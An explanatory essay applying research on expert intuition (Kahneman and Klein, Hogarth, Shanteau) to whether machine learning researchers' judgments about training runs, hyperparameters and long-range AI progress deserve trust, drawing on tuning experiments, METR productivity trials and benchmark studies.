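# When to trust machine learning researchers' intuition about AI progress

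## When expert intuition can be trusted

Machine learning researchers design and train AI models, and people often ask them how fast AI will advance. Their basic unit of work is the training run, which fits a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to data. Before a run, the researcher chooses hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each update) or the batch size (how many examples go into each update). Afterwards, the researcher usually scores the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to compare models. Someone who has done this several hundred times has surely learned something from it. Does that experience also help them predict how fast AI will advance over the next five or twenty years?

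People can develop skilled judgment, but only under conditions that an outsider can check. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes this as a consensus that has formed in the psychology of judgment since the 1990s. A central statement of it is Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying professionals whose intuition went right. They expected to find many disagreements but agreed most of the time, which is why the article is subtitled "A Failure to Disagree".

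### Two research traditions

Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, studies experienced people at work. In the 1980s Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how commanders of firefighting crews choose a course of action when they have no time to deliberate. They used interviews about unusual incidents to examine 156 decision points. In more than 80% of these, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar kind and knew what to do in such situations. Fewer than 12% showed signs of side-by-side comparison, although the team had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options and weigh those. The commander would imagine carrying out the action, then do it if it seemed to work, adjust it if it nearly did, and consider another only if adjusting it failed.

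The other famous case in Klein's tradition involves nurses in neonatal intensive care. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them step by step and listed the cues they had used. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became training material for newcomers.

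The scepticism in Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, goes back to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success or violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every comparison. Kahneman and Klein also cite a much later meta-analysis of 136 studies, in which formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference.

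Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a regression to each clinician's answers, then tested both on new cases. The regression was almost always more accurate than the clinician, although it used only that clinician's own weighting of the evidence, because it applied the weights the same way every time. People are less consistent. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker et al., 2017) describes a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. In 13% of the repeats, the same doctor's two estimates for the same patient differed by more than 20 percentage points.

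The two traditions disagreed partly because they used different standards of comparison. Klein's colleagues compare a professional with other professionals, while Kahneman's use the best available formula as the standard. Both camps can be right about the same experienced clinician, who may do better than a novice but worse than a regression. Any claim that AI researchers forecast well is similarly incomplete without a comparison, such as with the general public or a line through past data.

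### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Both men accept a definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, among other things. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon imagines a friend asking an expert cook how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly and adds that she has no systematic rules, only intuition and experience. Simon thinks her explanation matches the scientific theory of expertise. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information contains the answer, so intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Most people recognise a friend's face in the same way and could not list the features they go by. Recognition also accounts for much of an expert's skill. A chess master who plays many weaker opponents at once has almost no time to look ahead, but plays only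 a little worse than in a tournament.

If intuition is recognition, it requires an environment with cues that predict what happens next, and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuition develops only where both conditions are met.

They call the first property validity. In a high-validity environment, observable cues are reliably connected to what happens next. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, even if nobody on the scene can name the sign. A share price already reflects what the public knows about the company, so public information is almost useless for predicting the price's next move. Validity is a property of the environment, and a person's talent does not change it. Larrick and Feiler give the extreme case of a fair coin, where somebody may call several tosses correctly but nobody can get better at calling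 them.

Validity is a property of tasks more than of whole fields. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst estimating what a company's stock is worth has plenty of useful information, such as earnings, research spending, competitors and market growth, and analysts tend to reach similar estimates. Predicting how the price will then change is much harder, even for the same analyst studying the same company, because price changes are close to random. Whether "finance" or "AI" is predictable is therefore a vague question unless it specifies the task.

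A valid environment can still be full of uncertainty, as in Kahneman and Klein's example of poker. The best player at the table loses many hands, but the cards and the other players' behaviour carry information about which bets are better, and a player who learns to read them wins more over time. So neither an occasional bad miss nor an occasional spectacular hit shows whether an expert has skill. Kahneman and Klein place long-range political forecasting near the low end of the scale of validity. In Philip Tetlock's research, experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

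An adequate opportunity to learn means prolonged practice with feedback that is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed varies widely. A common estimate for chess mastery is 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler mention players who became grandmasters in about 3,000, and a small child learns to tell dogs from cats after seeing a modest number of each. Weather forecasters have close to ideal conditions, because they predict whether it will rain in the next 24 hours, find out within a day whether they were right, and repeat this daily for years. Practice also has to stay difficult, since 10,000 hours of easy medical cases will not make someone a master diagnostician.

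The two conditions can fail separately. Skyscraper fires follow physical regularities like any other fire, but a crew has had no chance to learn what one looks like when the heat shielding on the building's structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. A poor track record alone does not show which condition was missing. This matters because an organisation can often supply missing feedback, for instance by recording how often judgements prove correct, but it cannot make an irregular environment regular.

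This account covers only intuition, and people can know things in other ways. Larrick and Feiler stress collective learning. A medical student learns which treatments work from thousands of earlier studies, not by trial and error, and then develops finer skill through practice with patients. Kahneman and Klein add that where regularities are weak, a formula can still do better than chance because it detects faint cues and applies them consistently. A researcher whose intuition about the next decade deserves no trust might therefore still produce a useful forecast by fitting a curve to good data. The forecast would be useful because of the curve and the data, and someone who had never trained a model could produce it too.

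### Wicked environments

Some environments are worse than those that offer nothing to learn, because they give people plenty of experience that teaches the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "wicked" if its feedback is missing, delayed or misleading, and "kind" if its feedback is plentiful and accurate.

Hogarth's standard example comes from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. A physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and he went round the ward doing this without washing his hands between patients. The patients he picked out fell ill because he was infecting them. He had a large number of cases and a clear outcome for each, and every outcome seemed to confirm his skill.

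*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the idea practical by separating the setting in which a person learns from the target setting, where they use what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. The paper's running example is a personnel manager who selects applicants by a test score and then watches how the recruits perform. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If the recruits also get excellent mentors, their good performance is partly a result of having been chosen. And if the local university lowers its admission standards without the manager noticing, the relation the manager learned between score and performance comes from a different pool of applicants than the current one.

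More experience may not fix these problems, because it can just add more observations from the wrong setting. Hogarth and colleagues count it as a mismatch when somebody has to predict beyond the range of past observations, as forecasters of unprecedented AI capabilities do. They also note that change over time usually makes an environment wicked, but that the environment can still be kind if the pattern of change is visible in the learning setting, as it is with the seasons. This suggests that rapid change in AI does not by itself rule out learning to predict it, though much depends on whether the change has been regular and stays so.

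### Fractionated expertise

The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on expertise by profession in *Competence in experts* (1992). He found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Shanteau used this contrast to explain why two bodies of research had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied domains such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. He listed stable subject matter among the task characteristics that favour expertise, along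 with predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of James Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly, because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be excellent with figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill in judging whether its stock is underpriced.

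These boundaries are hard to see, both for professionals and for those who consult them. Kahneman worries most about finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts who know a great deal about one company, patient or conflict. They get ample feedback on some of their judgments, typically the short-term ones, which gives them good reason to be confident in those. That confidence then carries over to their long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. The same pattern may apply to AI researchers, who soon see the results of a training run but must wait years to check a forecast for 2040.

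Klein's subjects look better in this respect. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically decline to judge matters outside their competence, and a structural engineer will refer a client to a colleague who knows the material better. Kahneman and Klein connect this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. In a later interview with McKinsey, the management consultancy, the two still differed over problems that are nearly unique. Klein thought that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth considering as one piece of evidence, which must then be checked deliberately. Kahneman was warier, and would trust experts' intuition about things they have dealt with many times, as a surgeon has with a common operation, but much less about situations that are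 almost new.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein conclude that experts cannot feel whether a judgment comes from skill. An intuition comes to mind as a single answer, with no indication of its source. People's confidence depends largely on whether the information they have forms a consistent story, and information can do that even when there is little of it or when it repeats the same fact several times.

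As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and interviews. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and how they would turn out. Statistics from the training school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity.

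When an intuitive answer does not come from skill, it often comes from attribute substitution, which means unknowingly answering an easier question in place of a hard one. In Kahneman and Klein's example, people are told that Julie, who is about to graduate from college, read fluently at the age of four, and they are asked to guess her grade point average. Most people immediately think of a number about as impressive as reading at four. They have judged how precocious she was and converted that judgment into a grade.

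Suppose Julie's early reading was two standard deviations above the mean, and the correlation between early reading and college grades is 0.3 (an invented number, but the true correlation is not high). By linear regression, the best guess for her grades is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is good but unremarkable. The intuitive error is to leave out the 0.3 and predict grades as exceptional as her reading. An AI forecaster could make the same substitution. A researcher asked when machines will be able to do nearly all human work might, without noticing, answer the question of how impressive the newest model seemed last week. Knowing that model well would make the answer more vivid but would not correct it.

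Kahneman and Klein therefore advise assessing a person's judgment by how reliably cues in the environment predict outcomes and by the person's experience in learning those patterns, not by how confident the person is.

### Skill, discrimination and calibration

Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, we can also check the forecasters' record. It helps to distinguish skill at a task from skill at predicting its outcome, which people conflate in casual talk about "knowing the field." An engineer may complete nine out of ten training runs successfully yet give each one a 50% chance beforehand. Meteorologists can predict rain without having any influence on it. The typhoid physician made excellent predictions even though his medical practice was disastrous.

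Predictive skill has two components, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose two researchers forecast whether each of 20 training runs will beat the previous best result, and 10 of them do. One researcher gives every run a 50% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which run to launch. The other researcher gives ten runs an 80% chance, and eight of them succeed. This researcher gives the remaining ten a 20% chance, and two succeed. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they separate likely successes from likely failures.

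The Brier score reflects both components. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the run succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. The ten runs at 80% average (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16, and by symmetry so do the ten runs at 20%. The researcher who always said 50% scores 0.25.

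Some professionals are well calibrated in their own domains. Larrick and Feiler report that when the meteorologists in one well-known study gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Mellers and colleagues add professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers to the list. All of them work with frequent, unambiguous results. Elsewhere, studies usually find overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler note that when people say they are 90% sure of their predictions, they are typically right about 70% of the time. The Brier score for such a set of predictions is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score these people would have got by answering 50% throughout, even though they knew enough to be right more often than chance. Saying 70% would have improved their score to 0.21.

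## What machine learning researchers judge and what feedback they get

Machine learning researchers make many kinds of judgments, such as whether a training run is about to fail or when AI will match people at most work. These judgments differ greatly in how soon, how often and how clearly researchers learn whether they were right.

### Watching a run

While a model trains, researchers track its loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the data. The loss should fall, quickly at first and then slowly. Sometimes it jumps, then either recovers on its own or diverges, meaning it stays high or keeps climbing until somebody steps in.

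*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter language model on 992 chips. The team also released its logbook. Over two months, hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss diverged, the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and continued. Divergence tended to coincide with a spike in the activity of the model's last layer and a collapse in the loss scale, a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero. The team therefore chose copies from points where the loss scale was still healthy and after which the activity declined. Some other remedies failed quickly, such as a simpler rule for updating the parameters, which the team abandoned when training soon stopped making progress.

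Like the nurses studied in Klein's tradition, people watching a training run see cues before trouble and learn the outcome soon after. But they still raise many false alarms. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, quotes a 2025 conversation among people who trained it. Their work during the run included "a lot of watching loss curves". One of them guessed that when things looked really bad, they turned out fine about half the time, and thought that a lower share would mean the team wasn't looking closely enough. These false alarms aren't evidence of poor judgment, because tolerating them is reasonable when a missed fault can waste weeks of computing.

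### From small tests to a frontier model

Researchers settle many choices before a large training run with ablations, small experiments that add, remove or change one component. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) details the ablations for SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. The standard test was to train a model with 1 billion parameters, which took about a day and a half on eight chips. The team changed one thing at a time so that they would know what caused any improvement. Their more than 100 ablations, together with debugging, used 161,280 hours of chip time, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

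Hugging Face's team did so much testing partly because intuition had proved unreliable. For instance, the team reports that training on scientific papers often fails to improve a model and can make a small one worse, even though the papers look like excellent training material. The papers' style is probably too narrow.

Researchers also judge whether a small-scale result will hold in the large run. In the SmolLM3 team's experience, researchers can safely drop a change that hurts a small model, but a change that helps needs a longer test, preferably on a model close to the final one. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, contestants get feedback almost at once. The record was 2 minutes 20 seconds when *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* appeared, but the post warns that not all of the contestants'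 improvements will carry over to larger models.

Some teams have too little computing power to run so many tests. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Tay (2024) recalls building models at Reka, a startup with far less computing power than his previous employer, Google. Google could test many settings on small models and retest the best ones at several larger sizes. Reka ran only a few small tests and then relied on "Yolo" runs (from "you only live once"), which changed many settings at once based on intuition. Tay credits the good results largely to the intuition he and his colleagues had developed over their careers. He may be right, since a good first guess can greatly reduce the number of settings to try. But his account comes from a team whose runs succeeded, and he himself writes that they "fortunately" turned out well.

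Another difficulty is that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, usually goes beyond anything its makers have trained. The GPT-4.5 team aimed for a tenfold jump and prepared with several very large trial runs. They also had scaling laws, which are fitted formulas linking a model's error to the compute, data or parameters used. Even so, the projected finish was at one point roughly two years away, and the team brought it closer by fixing several problems during training.

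### Counting the outcomes

The table compares six judgments. Its figures are rough estimates for one person doing hands-on research for ten years.

| Judgment | Delay | Outcomes seen in a ten-year career | Clarity of outcome | Stability of the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this run diverge? | Minutes to days | Hundreds or more, few of them in very large runs | High | Fairly stable, though instability is more common in large models |
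| Which of two settings will work better? | Hours to days | About 2,500 | High if the difference exceeds random variation | Stable for similar models and data |
| Will a small-scale gain hold in the large run? | Weeks to months | Perhaps 10 to 50 | Moderate, since a large run combines many changes | Changes as models grow |
| Is this research idea worth pursuing? | Months, sometimes years | Perhaps 20 to 40 | Often disputed | Changes with the field's methods and interests |
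| How capable will the next frontier model be? | One to two years | Perhaps 5 to 10 | High for loss, lower for usefulness | Each model goes beyond earlier ones |
| When will AI match people at most work? | Years to decades | None so far | Depends on the definition | No precedent |

The figure of 2,500 assumes five small experiments a week, 50 weeks a year, for ten years. That pace is demanding but plausible when a test takes a day or two and several can run side by side. These experiments test local judgments, and their results arrive within hours to weeks.

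Now suppose that every January, starting in 2016, the researcher also forecasts what AI will be able to do in five years. By January 2026, the six forecasts made from 2016 to 2021 will have come due, which is about one outcome for every 400 small experiments.

Even six overstates the number of independent tests, because the forecasts cover overlapping periods. Any two made a year apart share four of their five years, and only the first and last of the six do not overlap. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 falls within four of the six periods, so a researcher who failed to foresee the advances behind it could be wrong four times for a single reason. Even if the six were independent yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about 11% of the time. It is hard to tell skill from luck with a record this short, and the forecaster can learn little from it.

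The 2,500 experiments are not fully independent either. Many use the same code and data, so one hidden fault can affect hundreds of them. Still, researchers can repeat a small experiment when they doubt its result, but they cannot rerun the years from 2016 to 2021.

Research taste, or skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, depends on both quick and slow feedback. A researcher soon learns whether an experiment gave a clear answer. Choosing problems is harder to practise because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of such feedback a year (Olah 2021, *Research Taste Exercises*). Olah suggests asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas, which gives much more feedback but of lower quality. The researcher may then learn to agree with the mentor even when the mentor is wrong. Olah warns that colleagues and advisers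 strongly shape a person's taste, and he quotes the researcher Christian Szegedy, who blames most of his own research errors on listening to respected mentors' criticism.

Professional success does not show that a researcher can predict which projects will work. Wei writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that an AI researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing one major work every few years. Such a researcher may be unable to say in advance which project will be the major one.

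Researchers are now running more experiments with AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little supervision. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher reached their highest level in mid-August, when its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents. Researchers could learn faster this way if they still predict the results and study them, but their intuition might improve less if an agent chooses the experiments and reports only the best result. Running more experiments doesn't let researchers check a five-year forecast any sooner.

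### How quick feedback can mislead

Researchers can draw false lessons from chance differences between runs. A run typically starts from random parameter values and processes its data in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can therefore get different scores. The SmolLM3 team found that scores on one benchmark for long texts varied so much between seeds that they used another benchmark.

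Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect, running each once. The best of the 20 will on average score almost 1.9 points above the true average. The researcher may conclude that this change works and remember it for years. Repeating the run with other seeds would probably expose the mistake, but that multiplies the cost, and few teams can afford to repeat a very large run.

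Small benchmarks add more noise. If a model solves about half of a benchmark's problems, its score has a standard error of roughly four percentage points with 164 problems, as in the coding test HumanEval, and 1.6 points with 1,000. Wei recommends using at least 1,000 problems.

Researchers also learn from other people's experiments, but they see a biased selection. Hugging Face notes that published reports "only show what worked". Olah advises paying attention when somebody else tries an idea you had, since you get feedback without running the experiment yourself, but you will usually hear about it only if they publish. A researcher who reads ten papers where a technique worked may never learn of thirty unpublished attempts where it failed. Hogarth's personnel manager had the same problem with rejected applicants. Public logbooks help because they include failures, and *Resources* (2024),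 a list of such logbooks, recommends them as one of the best ways to learn about unstable training.

Comparisons can mislead when the baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat, is poorly tuned. Suppose a researcher spends 40 runs finding the best learning rate for a new method, then compares it with an old method at settings copied from a different model. The new method wins, but the old one might have improved just as much with 40 runs of tuning. The researcher gets a fast, seemingly clear result and learns the wrong lesson from it. Comparisons can also mislead when the models differ in size. Some design changes add parameters, so the SmolLM3 team sometimes adjusted other dimensions to keep the models about the same size.

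A run can also look healthy when something is wrong with it. SmolLM3's main run went smoothly for two days, and its loss curve looked fine. But after about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), benchmark scores showed that the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The software that split the model across chips had used the same random seed for each part, which left the starting values correlated. The team had split the model the same way in earlier tests, and those results had seemed reasonable. They noticed the problem only because they could compare the run with saved copies of the predecessor. They then found and fixed the cause within a day and restarted the run.

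Often there is no such comparison, because nobody sees what would have happened with different choices. A Yolo run that involves 12 yes-or-no choices tests one of 4,096 possible combinations. If the model turns out well, its makers may feel that all 12 choices were right, even if three were harmful and the other nine made up for them. Wei made choices this way while working on deep research, an AI system that searches the web and writes reports, and later spent a month testing them one by one. He says he learned unique lessons from the tests about which kinds of training work well, lessons the original success had not taught him.

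### Developers who felt faster but were slower

A randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools saved experienced software developers time. The developers were not machine learning researchers, but the trial measured how far people can misjudge an effect when they never see what would have happened otherwise.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

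The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

They were much better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. This is fractionated expertise within a single job. Developers find out how long each task took when they finish it, but they do each task only once, with or without AI, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. That probably explains why hours of using the tools did not correct their beliefs, though the trial did not test this.

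Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine learning experts, from leading AI companies and universities, to predict the result. They knew the study's design and could earn money for accuracy. On average they predicted that AI would reduce the time by 38%, while 34 economics experts predicted 39%. So machine learning expertise gave almost no advantage on this question, and both groups were further off than the developers. But all 54 forecasts were about the same outcome, so they are not enough to tell how well such experts predict in general.

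The slowdown occurred with early-2025 tools, among developers who knew their large, mature projects very well. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new participants the estimated reduction was 4% (interval from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero.

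Those figures probably understate the benefit. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. Some also ran several agents at once, which made their time on any one task hard to measure. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. So a developer who correctly learned in early 2025 that AI slowed them down might have been wrong to still believe it a year later.

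In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR gave several reasons to doubt the size of such self-reported gains. Of the groups it examined, its own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, and METR suspects that they had the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed in mind. Knowing about that gap may have made them more cautious, but nobody measured whether their lower estimates were more accurate.

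## Whether experience helps in tuning and directing training runs

Researchers get faster and clearer feedback on their choice of hyperparameters than on almost anything else they judge, so if experience improves any of their judgments, it should improve this choice. The most direct test of this is small and several years old.

### Thirty-one people tune one image classifier

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people with different amounts of experience to tune the same neural network. Anand's master's thesis of the same title (2019) gives the details. The network sorted photographs into ten classes, such as churches, golf balls and chain saws. Participants controlled 15 hyperparameters through a web page. They had to choose values for four, including the batch size and the rule for updating the network's parameters. The other 11, including the learning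 rate, had default values that participants could keep.

Each person had up to 120 minutes. After submitting a set of values, they watched the loss while the network trained and could cancel a run that looked bad. If they let it finish, they saw its accuracy on validation images, which the network had not trained on. Everyone used the same data, network, random seed and type of chip, so only the chosen values differed. The team did not tell participants which network or dataset they were using, so that they could not look up good settings online. The team advertised the study as a contest, with a prize for the highest final accuracy.

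The participants tried 463 combinations, about 15 each. The team then trained the network ten times with each person's final choice and averaged its accuracy on a separate set of test images. The mean across participants was 56%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Accuracy rose with experience, with a Spearman correlation (which compares people's ranks on the two measures) of 0.60. With only 31 people, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.3 to 0.8, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but its strength is uncertain.

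More experienced participants also needed fewer tries to reach 25% or 50% accuracy. The gap was smaller at 75%, which few people reached. Anand counted people who never reached a threshold as if they had reached it on their last try, so a beginner who gave up after five tries would look faster than an expert who succeeded on the sixth.

The "experts" in this experiment were the 12 people with more than nine months of deep learning experience. Eight others had none, and 11 had nine months or less. In Anand's plot, accuracy jumps at about four months of experience and then levels off, so much of the correlation may come from the complete beginners. The experiment gives good reason to prefer someone who has trained networks before over someone who has not, but little reason to expect a person with ten years of practice to do better than a person with one year.

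Anand also compared the three groups with Levene's test and found significant differences between every pair. This test compares how widely scores are spread, not how high they are, so two groups that both average 60% could differ if one ranged from 20% to 90% and the other from 55% to 65%. The evidence that experienced people did better therefore comes from the correlation, and Levene's test adds only that scores varied more in some groups than in others.

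Participants could give a reason for each value they entered, and those with more experience less often said they were just guessing (a correlation of −0.58). Of the 23 people with some experience, 19 started with every suggested default. Everyone who started that way, experienced or not, finished above 50%. One participant, by contrast, ended with a learning rate of 8, when the default was 0.001. So some of the experienced participants' advantage may have come from knowing which settings to leave alone, which a beginner could learn from a short note. The experiment can't separate that knowledge from skill at reading a loss curve.

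The study also covered only one task and one network, and Anand recommends repeating it with other tasks and networks. Nobody had to predict how accurate a run would be before launching it, so the study did not measure calibration.

### Comparing people with automated search

Experienced people may do better than beginners and still do worse than a simple procedure, as Meehl's clinicians did. The simplest procedure for tuning is random search, which tries settings at random and keeps the best. The 320 random settings Anand tested on the same network averaged 42% accuracy, and the best reached just under 80%. The participants' average of 56% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they submitted their best settings, while the 42% includes every random failure. A fairer comparison would use the best of 15 random tries, the number the average participant made. That would probably raise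 random search's average a good deal, perhaps past 56%.

*Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022) found that survey participants used manual tuning more than any other method, including Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. The researchers who ran the survey knew of no hard evidence that manual tuning outperforms such methods. They noted that people often cannot explain why they chose a value, which makes their strategies hard to reproduce or test. A later review, *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), acknowledges that experienced practitioners may narrow the search intuitively, but warns that someone who adjusts settings after every result may end up exploiting quirks of the validation data.

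People won one early comparison. *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) compared several automated systems with human entries in two public contests on Kaggle, a data science competition website, and the best human results clearly beat all the systems. The people who overtook the best automated system had spent an average of 8.6 hours refining their first attempt. The comparison favored humans because it used the winners of open contests rather than typical entrants. Contestants could also redesign the whole procedure, which involves more than choosing good hyperparameters.

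In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, let an AI agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. According to VentureBeat, training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on a project that Karpathy had believed was already well tuned, and the agent caught things he had overlooked. Despite about two decades of experience, Karpathy had underestimated how much room for improvement was left. But nobody had a second expert run 700 experiments, so we don't know whether a person would have found the same changes.

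*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine automated methods using Karpathy's code. The team ran each method for 24 hours on one chip, in five-minute trials, with each of three seeds. The score was bits per byte, a form of loss, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting settings scored about 0.991. Random search over 14 hyperparameters lowered this to 0.987 on average. TPE, a conventional method that favours settings that resemble past successes more than past failures, reached 0.977, an improvement almost four times that of random search.

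TPE uses no knowledge of language models, but it applies the same rule to a complete record of its trials every time. More than half of the random trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% for TPE, which quickly found settings that would run. The best average score, 0.974, came from a hybrid in which a language model was given the state of a conventional optimizer in about 30% of trials and could replace the optimizer's proposed settings. Ferreira and colleagues think the combination works because language models contribute some knowledge of training and conventional methods keep better track of results. The combination might also work with an experienced person in place of the language model, but the study had no human participants.

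This comparison also makes the automated methods look somewhat better than they are. Karpathy's settings were a starting point for agents to improve on, so they may not be the best he could do in 24 hours. People chose the range of values to search for each hyperparameter, so every method that used those ranges benefited from some human knowledge. Each method's result is its best validation score out of hundreds of trials, which carries the same risk of exploiting quirks that the 2024 review describes for tuning by hand.

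In METR's 2024 evaluation on broader machine learning tasks, AI agents did better than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had eight. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast, though most of those solutions achieved nothing. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing people and agents by cost, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents. METR illustrated the idea with the NanoGPT speedrun, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

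### Choosing experiments for a coding agent to run

Besides tuning hyperparameters, a skilled researcher designs experiments and interprets their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this part of research taste. The benchmark, published in October, has eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. In an example task that they published but did not use, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The score is the resulting model's loss, averaged over the languages.

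The person or AI model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent (always Anthropic's Opus 4.8) writes the code and runs it on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The agent reports the results without interpreting them or suggesting what to try next, and it doesn't know whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Fast programmers therefore gain no advantage, and differences in score mostly reflect which experiments participants chose and what they concluded from them. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

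Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience related to their task and spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. They were not allowed to use AI to help design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

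The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert baseline takes 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker attempt and find when the stronger one first reached it. They average the multipliers over repeated runs and over tasks.

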